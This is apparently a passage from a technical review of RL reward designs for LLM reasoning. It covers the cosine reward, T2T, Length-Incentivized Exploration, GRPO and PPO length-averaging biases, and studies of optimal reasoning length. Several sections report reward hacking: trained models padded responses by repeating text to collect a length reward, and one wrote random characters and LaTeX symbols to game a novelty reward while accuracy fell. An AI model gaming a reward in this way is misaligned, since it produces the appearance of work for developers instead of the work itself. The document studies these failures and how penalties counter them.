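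All these methods need a checker or an expert's solution to compare with, but their other requirements differ:

| Remedy | Extra attempts | Reference solutions | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties, including NAPO | No | No | No |
| Larger groups | Yes | No | No |
| EDEN | No | No | No |
| NudgeRL | No | No | Small model to name techniques |
| "Try again" (UFO) | Up to four more turns | No | No |
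| Partial solutions | Several exercises per problem | Yes | GPT-4.1 to check the problems |
| SRL | An exercise for each step | Yes, in steps | Stronger model to write them |

If a model's pass rate on a problem is 1%, 300 attempts will probably include a success, and the developer needs no other help. At 0.001%, the same chance of success takes about 300,000 attempts, and a partial solution is likely to be cheaper even if a person has to write it. Pass rates this low are hard to measure, so a reasonable approach is to add attempts first and use reference solutions for the problems the model still fails. For problems without a known solution, such as open research questions, the options are more attempts, more varied attempts and penalties, which have the weakest evidence of the three.

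A stronger model helps only if training uses it well. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, the 0.8-billion-parameter model started with an average score of 25.2 on text tasks. A distillation method that trained it to match a teacher's output lowered the score to 23.2, while GRPO without a teacher raised it from 25.2 to 28.7.

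## Rewards that ask for longer reasoning after a wrong answer

When every attempt at a problem fails, the checker gives them all the same reward. The attempts usually differ in length, so a length reward gives GRPO different rewards to compare. Several schemes use a length reward to favor longer wrong attempts, and most also favor shorter correct ones. They are based on the assumption that a model often fails because it stops reasoning too soon. If it fails for another reason, such as not knowing a theorem, the reward still encourages more tokens, which the model can produce without reasoning.

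### The cosine reward

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* while trying to keep training stable. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and then trained them with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Both models wrote longer and longer responses until many exceeded the limit of about 16,000 tokens. Training accuracy then declined, at times to almost zero.

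Their remedy, the cosine reward, follows three rules. A correct attempt earns more than a wrong one, a short correct attempt earns more than a long correct one, and a long wrong attempt loses less than a short wrong one. If L is the attempt's length and L_max is the limit, the reward is

$$R(L) = r_{\text{long}} + \frac{r_{\text{short}} - r_{\text{long}}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

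The reward starts at r_short for an attempt of zero length and moves smoothly to r_long at the limit. In the main experiments these two values were 2 and 1 for correct attempts, and −10 and 0 for wrong ones. An attempt that reached the limit got −10. (The paper's appendix prints a formula that swaps the two ends if one fills it in as the main text does, so anyone implementing it should check the direction.)

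| Length as a share of the limit | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −10 |
| 1/4 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | −5 |
| 3/4 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −10 | −10 |

Below the length limit, correct attempts always receive higher rewards than wrong ones, but a change in length can affect the reward more than a change in correctness. Extending a wrong attempt from half the limit to three quarters raises its reward by 3.5 points, while making that longer attempt correct adds only another 2.6. The sizes of these differences matter because Yeo and colleagues trained with PPO, which, unlike GRPO, doesn't rescale rewards separately for each problem.

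With these numbers, answering at half the limit has a positive expected reward only if the answer has more than a 77% chance of being right. At three quarters of the limit, the threshold falls to 56%. Yeo and colleagues describe the effect as a trained aversion to risk. They found that responses became longer when they lowered the reward for correct answers relative to the penalty for wrong ones. When they made the reward for correct answers rise with length, responses grew very rapidly.

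With the cosine reward, Llama's response length and training accuracy were much steadier. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the plain reward collapsed, while training it with the cosine reward and a repetition penalty raised its score from 84.0 to 85.9 on MATH-500 and from 24.4 to 26.9 on the 2024 AIME. Fine-tuning on QwQ's solutions had already raised these scores from 52.0 and 13.3, so it accounted for most of the improvement. The main benefit of the cosine reward was that it kept training stable.

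### Earning the reward by repetition

After enough training, Llama learned to get the length reward without solving more problems. On hard questions, it made its attempts longer by repeating itself. It also wrote the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. The incentive to write longer attempts was strongest when training accuracy was low, because most attempts were then wrong, and wrong answers got more reward for being longer.

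Yeo and colleagues responded with a penalty on repeated text. Whenever a sequence of 40 tokens had already appeared in the same attempt, the program subtracted 0.05 for each token in the repeated sequence. The penalty for 200 repeated tokens was therefore 10 points, as much as the whole range of the length reward for wrong answers. With the penalty, responses became shorter and test scores improved. But the penalty applies only to exact copies, so a model can restate the same thought in new words without losing points.

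The repetition penalty worked better when it applied near the repetition rather than to the whole attempt. PPO can discount later rewards, so that each token is credited mainly with the rewards that soon follow it. The fine-tuned Llama scored 50.4 on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning. Training raised this to 55.7 with no discounting of the penalty and to 58.0 with a discount factor of 0.999. The 2024 AIME score was slightly lower with discounting, at 4.6 compared with 5.0 without it.

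Discounting the reward for the answer itself hurt performance. With a discount factor of 0.99 for both rewards, the MATH-500 score fell to 47.9, lower than before training. In these runs the model wrote "alternatively" more often because it abandoned approaches that didn't work right away. Counting that word is therefore a poor way to measure useful exploration, since the count can rise while reasoning gets worse.

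### T2T

*Thickening-to-Thinning* (T2T; Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three rules to GRPO and also takes the problem's difficulty into account. The name refers to advice attributed to the Chinese mathematician Hua Luogeng that a student should first read a book "thick" by working through every detail, then "thin" by condensing it. In T2T, the thick stage is long reasoning on problems the model fails, and the thin stage is short reasoning on problems it has mastered.

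T2T first turns an attempt's length into a score s between 0 and 1. In the experiments, s was the number of tokens divided by 4,096, and any attempt longer than that scored 1. If q is the group's success rate, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \alpha\, s\, q & \text{if the attempt is correct} \\ \alpha\, s\,(1-q) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The constant α, set to 0.2, controls the strength of the length terms. Within a group, short correct attempts earn the most, followed by long correct ones, long wrong ones and short wrong ones. The longest correct attempt earns at least 1 − α = 0.8 more than the longest wrong one, whatever the success rate. Length can therefore never outweigh correctness, although it can under the cosine reward.

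As the model improves, the factors q and 1 − q shift the emphasis from rewarding length in wrong attempts to penalizing it in correct ones. At a success rate of 1/8, a wrong attempt can gain up to 0.175 from its length, while a correct one can lose at most 0.025. At 7/8, the two limits are swapped.

Suppose one attempt in eight is correct and the lengths vary as follows. The table assumes that training divides the advantages by the standard deviation:

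| Attempts | Tokens | T2T reward | Advantage with T2T | Advantage with plain GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct | 2,048 | 0.988 | +2.62 | +2.65 |
| Two wrong | 1,024 | 0.044 | −0.56 | −0.38 |
| Two wrong | 2,048 | 0.088 | −0.42 | −0.38 |
| Two wrong | 3,072 | 0.131 | −0.27 | −0.38 |
| One wrong | 4,096 | 0.175 | −0.12 | −0.38 |

The correct attempt's advantage barely changes. The wrong attempts all still have negative advantages, so training makes each of them less likely, but it penalizes the short ones most. In a mixed group like this one, the advantages depend mainly on the checker, and T2T's preference for length adjusts them only modestly.

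### Why the strength of the length term can cancel

In an all-failed group the checker contributes nothing, and the effect of T2T is quite different. The success rate q is 0, so every attempt earns αs. If s̄ is the average length score and σ is the standard deviation of the scores, the rewards have a mean of αs̄ and a standard deviation of ασ. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

$$A_i = \frac{\alpha s_i - \alpha\bar{s}}{\alpha\sigma} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma}$$

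The constant α cancels out, so the advantages are the same whether a developer sets it to 0.2 or 0.002, as long as the small constant in GRPO's denominator remains negligible. The update is then full-sized, even though it depends only on length.

If a group has two wrong attempts at each of the four lengths in the table, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, from shortest to longest. Their average size is 0.89, compared with 0.66 for a plain GRPO group with one success in eight. By this measure, the group with no correct answers changes the model more than the group with one. The longer wrong attempts have positive advantages, so training makes them more likely.

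A small difference in length is enough. If all eight attempts fail, four with 2,000 tokens each and four with 2,010, the rewards differ by about 0.0005. After the division, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the four longer attempts had been correct. A small format bonus causes the same problem when every attempt fails, but length causes it more often because attempts almost never have identical lengths.

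On very hard problems, the sampled answers in a group are usually all wrong. These groups push the model in a consistent direction because the length signal rewards using more tokens on every problem the model fails, whereas what makes an answer correct differs from problem to problem.

The same cancellation happens when every attempt is correct, but the sign is reversed, so the shortest attempts get the largest advantages. GRPO-LEAD's length term also has this effect.

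Without the division, α still controls the size of the length signal. The advantages in the all-failed example would range from −0.075 to +0.075, with an average size of 0.05. The average size in a group with one success would be 0.22, so the length signal would stay well below the signal from a correct answer. A developer who wants T2T to have only a mild effect should therefore leave out the division, at least in groups where all the attempts get the same mark.

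It isn't clear whether Lin and colleagues divided the advantage by the group's standard deviation, because they don't report that setting. Their formula only subtracts the group mean, but they call it the estimator used in GRPO and say they followed GRPO's procedure, which normally includes the division.

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with α at 0.1 and at 0.2 and found almost no difference in accuracy. Response length changed slightly more with the larger value. They conclude that the method doesn't need careful tuning. If they did divide, however, α had no effect in groups that were all correct or all wrong, so the two runs should have been similar anyway. The result is therefore a hint that they divided, but it would also fit an undivided update in which the length terms matter little.

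The cap on the length score limits the effect in either case. Attempts could run to 8,192 tokens in training, but every attempt longer than 4,096 tokens gets a length score of 1. If all the failed attempts at a problem are longer than that, their rewards are equal and the model again learns nothing from the group. After ordinary GRPO training, Qwen3-4B's responses to AIME problems averaged about 4,800 tokens, so T2T may do little or nothing to encourage longer reasoning on problems of that difficulty.

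### What T2T achieved

Lin and colleagues trained five open models for 275 steps on a set of 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem, and compared T2T with GRPO. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@64:

| Model | AIME 2024, GRPO | AIME 2024, T2T | AIME 2025, GRPO | AIME 2025, T2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 20.6 / 47.7 | 21.3 / 50.7 | 14.8 / 28.9 | 15.2 / 28.8 |
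| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.7 / 20.9 | 15.2 / 25.4 | 3.2 / 6.6 | 3.6 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.8 / 14.7 | 9.6 / 21.7 | 7.7 / 15.6 | 5.4 / 16.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.3 / 48.6 | 33.4 / 56.3 | 21.3 / 48.5 | 23.0 / 49.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1 / 56.1 | 39.6 / 59.6 | 22.4 / 51.5 | 24.5 / 57.9 |

For Qwen3-14B, pass@64 on the 2025 AIME rose from 51.5 to 57.9, or about two more problems out of 30. The same model's pass@1 on the 2024 contest rose by 10.5 points, the study's largest pass@1 gain over GRPO. Lin and colleagues also tested MATH-500 and AMC23. Across the five models and four benchmarks, T2T scored higher in 34 of the 40 pass@1 and pass@64 comparisons and tied in two.

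GRPO did better in the other four. Three of these involve the smallest model, which scored 68.9 on MATH-500 with GRPO and 66.9 with T2T, and had slightly lower pass@64 with T2T on AMC23 and the 2025 AIME. The fourth is pass@1 on the 2025 AIME for Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 7.7 with GRPO and 5.4 with T2T. Lin and colleagues say that the 1.5-billion-parameter model tended to fall into repetitive loops when it tried to reason at length, especially on difficult problems. Yeo and colleagues had seen the same failure a year earlier, and T2T's reward includes no penalty for repetition.

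T2T also had mixed results against Weighted-REINFORCE, which mainly penalizes wrong answers. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-3B scored 12.6 at pass@1 with Weighted-REINFORCE and 9.6 with T2T. T2T did better on AMC23, scoring 57.0 against 52.5.

Outside mathematics, T2T made little difference. On the BIG-Bench Hard reasoning tasks, it scored 0.1 points lower than GRPO with Qwen2.5-3B and 0.2 points lower with Qwen3-4B. On a set of programming exercises, the two methods scored within a point of each other.

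### Where T2T's gains come from

Lin and colleagues removed parts of the reward and trained Qwen2.5-3B again. These are averages over the four benchmarks, calculated from their separate scores:

| Training | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.3 | 38.4 |
| Shorter correct attempts only | 29.1 | 41.3 |
| Longer wrong attempts only | 29.3 | 43.8 |
| Both, without the difficulty factors | 29.9 | 44.1 |
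| Full T2T | 30.5 | 45.0 |

Favoring longer wrong attempts produced 5.4 points of the 6.6-point gain in pass@64. This is the best evidence that the reward for failures is useful. The preference for short correct attempts also helped on its own, even though it gives no signal when every attempt fails. The difficulty factors, which distinguish T2T from a fixed reward for length, added 0.6 points to pass@1 and 0.9 to pass@64.

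The lengths of the trained models' responses complicate the explanation. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-3B wrote responses about 9% longer with T2T than with GRPO, but Qwen3-14B's responses were 9% shorter and Qwen3-4B's were 14% shorter. Pass@1 improved by 10.5 points for Qwen3-14B and 4.1 points for Qwen3-4B. Both models fail most of their attempts at AIME problems, so their average response should have become longer if the reward for longer failures had been the main influence.

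During Qwen3-14B's training, its wrong attempts got longer and its correct ones shorter, as the reward is designed to encourage. Part of this may be due to a change in which problems the model solves. As a model improves, it fails mainly on problems that need long solutions, so its average wrong attempt would get longer even without a length reward. Lin and colleagues argue that such changes hide some of the reward's effect, because newly solved hard problems also add long attempts to the correct group.

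T2T also kept entropy higher than GRPO did for both models whose curves Lin and colleagues show, including Qwen3-4B, whose entropy fell under GRPO. More variety among attempts could explain the higher pass@64 even if the attempts were not longer. When every attempt in a group fails, T2T reinforces some and penalizes others, so rewarding length may also work partly by varying what the model tries.

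Lin and colleagues give an example of the behavior they hope for. The problem asks for a coefficient in a formula that writes (sin x)⁷ as a sum of sines. The model trained with GRPO recalled the formula incorrectly and answered 7/8. The model trained with T2T wrote a longer solution, substituting three values of x and solving the resulting equations, and got the correct answer, 35/64. It succeeded because it derived the coefficient instead of relying on recall, but one chosen example can't show how often this happens.

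### Length-Incentivized Exploration

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, offer a theoretical reason to reward length. They want a model to propose, test and revise several ideas within a single response, and they measure how much ground a response covers by counting its distinct sequences of ten tokens. This count can't exceed the response's length, so covering more ground takes more tokens. But a model rarely produces very long responses. If the chance of stopping at each token is never below ε, the probability of a response with L tokens is less than

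$$(1-\epsilon)^{L-1}$$

which shrinks exponentially as L grows. Wang and colleagues call this the "Shallow Exploration Trap".

The bound is correct but may mean little in practice, because ε can be tiny. In the middle of a calculation, a model may assign a probability of one in a million to ending its response. With ε at that value, the bound for a response of 8,000 tokens is 0.992, which rules out almost nothing. Wang and colleagues also report a correlation above 0.96 between length and the number of distinct sequences during training, which is unsurprising because nearly every new token adds one to the count.

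Their method, Length-Incentivized Exploration (LIE), sets a target for each problem. The target is the length of the starting model's response to that problem plus a fixed increment. A wrong attempt that falls short of the target loses

$$\eta\,(L_{\text{target}} - L), \qquad \eta = \frac{0.3}{9000}$$

and attempts that are correct or long enough lose nothing. If the starting model used 2,000 tokens and the increment is 500, a wrong attempt with 1,900 tokens loses 0.02. Unlike T2T and the cosine reward, LIE doesn't favor shorter correct attempts, and it stops asking for more once a failed attempt reaches its target.

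Wang and colleagues state that they divide advantages by the standard deviation, so the cancellation derived for T2T applies here as well. Length penalties far smaller than the reward of 1 for a correct answer can therefore produce equally large advantages. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem fail, seven reach the target length and one is 100 tokens short. The short attempt loses only 0.003, but its advantage is −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38, the same values as in a group with seven correct answers and one mistake. The push toward longer attempts ends when all eight reach the target without repeating themselves too much, because their rewards are then equal. T2T's push continues until attempts reach a length that is the same for every problem.

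LIE also subtracts a fixed penalty, β = 0.6, for repetition. Wang and colleagues presumably mean to apply it once if any ten-token sequence occurs more than ten times, but the printed formulas are ambiguous. Read literally, one of them penalizes a response only if all its sequences pass that threshold, and β appears in two places, which would reduce the penalty to 0.36. Even if the penalty works as presumably intended, the rule is much looser than the one Yeo and colleagues used. A model could fill 5,000 tokens by writing the same 500-token passage ten times without being penalized.

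### LIE's results

Wang and colleagues tested LIE mainly on Qwen3-4B-Base. They added it to GRPO, to GRPO with a looser upper limit on how far an update can raise a probability, and to GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses. Each cell gives the average score without LIE and then with it:

| Algorithm | Five mathematics benchmarks | Three other reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
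| GRPO | 43.6 → 46.9 | 63.0 → 65.7 |
| GRPO, looser clipping | 49.9 → 52.6 | 66.1 → 66.1 |
| GSPO | 49.4 → 53.8 | 66.1 → 67.6 |

The paper's abstract reports average gains of 4.4 points on mathematics and 2.7 points on other tasks, but these come from different runs. The 4.4-point gain was with GSPO, where the gain outside mathematics was 1.5 points, and the 2.7-point gain was with plain GRPO. Scores on some individual benchmarks fell. With plain GRPO, for example, the score on the 2025 AIME dropped from 18.7 to 16.4.

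LIE also improved other models. With GSPO, it added 7.6 points on mathematics for a base model with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.5 points for one with 8 billion. With T2T, by contrast, the smallest model gained the least. LIE's penalty for repetition may protect small models from the loops that Lin and colleagues saw. The small model in the T2T study had also already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1, while LIE's had not.

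Testing each penalty alone showed that the length and repetition penalties correct each other's faults. With only the length penalty, responses became extremely long and the share of distinct sequences dropped sharply, which Wang and colleagues call "thought padding". With only the repetition penalty, responses stayed varied but short. The full method gave the highest and steadiest accuracy.

Increments of 100 and 500 tokens produced steady growth in length and accuracy. With an increment of 8,000 tokens, the model couldn't fill the required length with real reasoning and collapsed into repetition. In an all-failed group, the larger target leaves the penalties with no stopping point, though the division derived above keeps them from getting stronger.

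The repetition threshold had a smaller effect. With the looser-clipping version of GRPO, the mathematics average was 52.7 at a threshold of 10 occurrences and 51.5 at either 6 or 15, compared with 49.9 without LIE. A strict threshold may penalize legitimate repetition, since mathematical solutions often have to restate expressions. Changing β from 0.6 to 0.3 made responses longer but left accuracy about the same.

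A second stage of training with a limit of 12,000 tokens instead of 8,192 raised the mathematics average from 53.8 to 56.3. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that the method keeps scaling. They don't report a second stage of ordinary GSPO with the same limit, so the extra training and the higher limit could account for some or all of the increase.

To see whether longer responses contained more ideas, the researchers had Claude 3.7 label the reasoning in the models' responses. LIE raised the number of times the model backtracked from 103 to 121. In a sample of 40 AIME responses, the average length of the longest chain of steps rose from 13.8 to 14.75, and the average number of branches rose from 2.15 to 2.3. These changes suggest that the added text wasn't all padding, but they are small, and a longer response has more room for every kind of step.

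### A measure of diversity that the model gamed

Wang and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler way to broaden a model's exploration, which was to reward the number of distinct sequences directly. The count rose sharply at first, but then the model began to write strings of random characters and irrelevant LaTeX symbols. Almost every such string is new, so the model kept earning reward while its accuracy fell.

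This is the opposite of the repetition that Yeo and colleagues observed. The easiest way for a model to earn a length reward is to copy its earlier text. A novelty reward rules out copying, but a model can earn it by producing noise. LIE avoids both extremes by requiring only slightly more length than the starting model used and penalizing only heavy repetition, but it doesn't measure whether the new text helps solve the problem.

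### Letting difficulty set the target

T2T uses the group's success rate to decide how much length should count, which is possible only in training, when a checker marks several attempts. AdaCtrl, by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), trains the model to judge a problem's difficulty itself and to reason longer on problems it considers hard. Users can also choose the amount of reasoning with a tag. Wang and colleagues group AdaCtrl with methods meant to save tokens, whereas LIE uses more tokens to solve more problems. The model can still judge difficulty after training, but if it mistakes a hard problem for an easy one, it cuts its reasoning short when more might have helped.

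ARES, a 2025 method for models that work with images and text, adjusts entropy rather than length to a problem's difficulty. It encourages more stretches of high entropy on hard problems and fewer on easy ones. Repeated text would earn little from such a reward because its next token is easy to predict, but random text could earn a lot. An entropy reward therefore needs protection against noise, just as a length reward needs protection against repetition.

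## Whether longer reasoning is better reasoning

T2T, LIE and the cosine reward lengthen a model's failed attempts by design, but responses often grow longer in training even when the reward doesn't depend on length. R1-Zero's responses did, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason more carefully. Some of the growth may instead come from the way training programs average the loss over tokens.

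### Why long wrong answers get smaller penalties

GRPO's original loss averages over the tokens in each attempt before it averages over the group. If an attempt has advantage A and length L, each of its tokens gets a push of A/L. With one success in eight attempts, the pushes per token are:

| Length of attempt | If wrong (A = −0.38) | If correct (A = +2.65) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | −0.00038 | +0.00265 |
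| 8,000 tokens | −0.000047 | +0.00033 |

Training therefore penalizes each token of the 8,000-token wrong answer one eighth as much as each token of the 1,000-token one. Liu and colleagues identified this bias and concluded that it favors shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer answer also has more tokens to add up. This is true of the loss itself, which equals −A just before an update, whatever the length. But the model changes according to the loss's gradient. An attempt's log-probability is the sum over its tokens, so if we treat the advantage as fixed, the average update is

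$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A(y)}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A(y)}{|y|}\right]$$

where |y| is the length of attempt y. Dividing by length has the same effect as training without the division on a reward of A/L, and for a wrong attempt that reward gets better as the attempt gets longer.

The bias lengthens some responses and shortens others. A group's advantages add up to zero, so if length were unrelated to correctness, the preference for short correct responses and the preference for long wrong ones would cancel. But when the model has some indication of how an attempt is going, it learns to keep writing when it is probably wrong and to stop early when it is probably right. Plain GRPO can even shorten responses overall. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), they shrank to almost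 nothing.

Dr. GRPO removes the bias by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of by each attempt's length. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so all tokens in a group count equally, although each counts for less when the attempts are long. *What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO when responses grow longer but accuracy doesn't improve. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source PPO programs, even though PPO's definition doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because all blocks of text have the same length.

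In Liu and colleagues' experiments, responses grew with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, but only with GRPO did they keep growing after the reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) keeps that division and compares the two ways of averaging. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with averaging inside each attempt, its wrong answers became much longer than its correct ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trained stably either way. Early in training, the standard deviation of lengths among attempts at the same problem was 110% of the mean for the base model and 45% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so dividing by length distorted the base model's updates more.

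Nohara and colleagues also tried GFPO, a method meant to shorten responses by training only on the shortest attempts in each group. They kept the shortest 8 of 16 attempts, and responses got longer than in ordinary training. They suspect this happened because the method discards long wrong answers and so never penalizes them.

### PPO with negative rewards

Fatemi and colleagues, who work at the company Wand AI, make a separate argument about PPO, whose second network predicts the reward from the text so far. Suppose the only reward r comes at the end, and let R be the difference between r and the network's last prediction. If the predictions barely change from one token to the next, the advantage of a token k places before the end is about λ^k R, where λ is a setting usually equal to 0.95. The last token gets the full R, a token 14 places earlier gets about half, and a token 100 places earlier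 gets less than 1%. These advantages add up to R/(1 − λ), or 20R. Averaging over the L tokens in the response gives

$$\mathrm{loss} \approx -\frac{R}{L\,(1-\lambda)}$$

If R is −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a 1,000-token response and 0.00125 for an 8,000-token one, so a longer wrong answer has a lower loss. When R is positive, a shorter answer has a lower loss.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

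- The program divides the loss by the response's length. Without this division, the total is −20R at any length, so the PPO argument largely describes the same averaging bias in a different algorithm.
- λ is less than 1. If it equals 1, the main term no longer depends on length.
- Predictions change very little between tokens. In the worst case, the approximation is safe for a 1,000-token response only if each change is well below 0.0005.
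- R has the same sign as r. On a problem the model never solves, an accurate network would learn to predict the penalty, and R would shrink toward zero.

The penalty falls mostly on the last few tokens, including the one that ends the response, so the update makes the model less likely to stop there. This is a stronger reason to expect longer responses than a lower loss, which doesn't prove that the gradient points toward them.

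To test whether minimizing the loss makes responses longer, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response received a reward of −0.5. The responses grew longer as the loss fell, which they call direct evidence that it does. However, the loss formula includes length, so the loss would fall as responses grew longer, whatever the cause.

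### What happens on problems the model mostly fails

In PPO, more failures lead to more updates that favor longer responses. Fatemi and colleagues gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −0.5, so the average reward is negative for any problem with a pass rate below 1/3. At a pass rate of 1/8, the average is −0.31.

In GRPO, failures have a more limited effect. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) predicts that responses will lengthen early in training because GRPO then mostly gives negative rewards. When one attempt in eight succeeds, seven have negative advantages, compared with four when half succeed. But each of the seven advantages is −0.38 instead of −1, so their total size falls from 4 to 2.65. Hard problems therefore extend the bias toward longer responses to more of the model's attempts without making it stronger overall.

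Schemes that emphasize failures can strengthen the bias toward longer wrong attempts. Linear-R, for example, gives each wrong attempt an advantage of −1, even when all eight fail and no success balances the penalties. If the program averages the loss within each attempt, each penalty favors longer failures. A developer who combines this averaging with extra weight on failures may therefore unintentionally reward length.

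When every attempt at a problem fails, plain GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero. Fatemi and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on four problems it couldn't solve, and its responses collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. Only the KL penalty was still influencing training, and they suggest that shorter responses incur a smaller penalty.

The evidence that hard problems lengthen responses is weak. Fatemi and colleagues trained the model on three sets of four AIME problems, with average pass rates of 37.5%, 25% and 16%. With both PPO and GRPO, responses got shorter as accuracy rose on all three sets, even though most attempts failed at first. Wand AI's post about the research, *From Prolixity to Precision*, describes a harder set with a pass rate of about 6%, on which responses grew longer, but the paper doesn't include that set. If that result holds, responses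 lengthen only when successes are very rare.

Fatemi and colleagues address this with a second phase of training on a few problems that the model sometimes solves. After PPO training on eight such problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The rise came entirely from multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy went from 40.6% to 53.1%. Accuracy on the three mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points.

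### Why longer responses can look better or worse than they are

Length and accuracy are hard to separate in R1-Zero because both increased during training. Liu and colleagues compared its responses to 500 MATH questions with those of its base model. Correct responses had grown from an average of 621 characters to 4,965, and wrong ones from 1,039 to 8,206, roughly an eightfold increase for each. R1-Zero also solved many more of the questions, but these figures can't show how much the extra length contributed to that improvement.

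Comparing correct and wrong answers from the same model has the opposite problem. On the 2024 AIME, Fatemi and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter model's correct answers averaged 7,462 tokens and its wrong ones 14,269. They take this as evidence that brevity and accuracy are linked. A simpler explanation for such gaps, from Liu and colleagues, is that hard questions need longer answers and also produce more mistakes. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that the best length depends on both the task and the model, and is greater for models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

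### A controlled comparison of lengths

Nohara and colleagues changed length through training. They took three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters and trained each several times with different penalties on long responses, or with none. All the runs for a given model and task used the same problems and the same number of steps. One of the penalties, ALP, sets the reward to

$$R = r - \beta L \max\left(q, \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

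where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, q is the success rate and G is the number of attempts. The penalty is strongest on easy problems, but it also shortens wrong answers, whereas T2T lengthens them. Raising β produced models with shorter and shorter responses.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length on all four mathematics benchmarks and on programming tests. The peak remained when every run had the same computing time. It also remained when the test allowed responses of up to 64,000 tokens, so the length limit alone didn't explain why the longest responses did worse. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% without a penalty, when its responses exceeded 12,000 tokens.

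The peak didn't appear in every test. Qwen3-1.7B did as well without a penalty as with the best one, or slightly better. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the smaller and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the larger. Nohara and colleagues suggest that the best length may be beyond the range they tested because this contest is harder. But the larger model's best scores on the two contests were only about three points apart, which makes difficulty a weak explanation. Each contest also has so few problems that the location of a peak is uncertain.

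To find out why accuracy stopped rising, they sampled many answers to each problem and looked at the most common one. This answer was correct on more and more problems as responses got longer, even where the accuracy of a single answer levelled off or fell. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| Reasoning | Correct answers, problem A | Correct answers, problem B | Most common wrong answer, problem B | Average accuracy | Most common answer is correct |
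|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% | On A only |
| Long | 65% | 45% | 15% | 55% | On both |

With longer reasoning, the model gives the popular wrong answer to problem B less often, so the correct answer becomes the most common. But on problem A, some answers that used to be correct are replaced by various wrong ones. Nohara and colleagues measure this spread as the share of answers that differ from the most common one. In the example, this share rises from 25% to 45%. It also rose at the longest reasoning lengths in their experiments, though they don't establish why.

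The best length depends on how people use the model. Medium-length reasoning is often better if they take a single answer, but long reasoning may be better if they sample dozens and take the most common one, though this uses much more compute. Unlike pass@k, taking the most common answer doesn't require a checker to pick out the correct one.

Penalizing long responses favors methods that lead to shorter solutions, so the penalties may have changed which methods the models use as well as how much they write.

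### Hard problems under a length limit

*The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested which problems best teach a model to be brief. In their main experiments, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with eight attempts per problem and gave a reward of 1 only for correct answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Responses first shortened quickly, for example from 6,000 tokens to 2,000. Accuracy then improved while length stayed about the same.

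When the researchers trained only on problems with pass rates above one half, scores on the 2025 AIME were about as good as with the full set, or slightly better. When they trained only on the remaining, harder problems, entropy rose sharply, responses became very short, and accuracy fell.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a length penalty on wrong attempts, but under their reward a wrong attempt gets 0 at any length. Their other explanation, that rewarded attempts are too rare, fits better. If two of eight attempts at a hard problem are correct, one with 3,000 tokens and one with 7,000, only the shorter one is within the 4,000-token limit and earns a reward. Its advantage is +2.65, while the longer solution gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong attempts. If hard problems usually need more than 4,000 tokens, training pushes the model away from most of its correct solutions.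 The result is a reason for caution about combining hard problems with a tight limit, but it is weak evidence about training on hard problems with an ordinary reward.

In further experiments, Wu and colleagues left some attempts out of the update:

| Attempts left out | Result |
|---|---|
| All wrong attempts | Responses collapsed to very short ones |
| Correct attempts over the limit | Higher accuracy and longer responses |
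| All attempts over the limit | Responses grew past the limit, and the long ones were mostly wrong |

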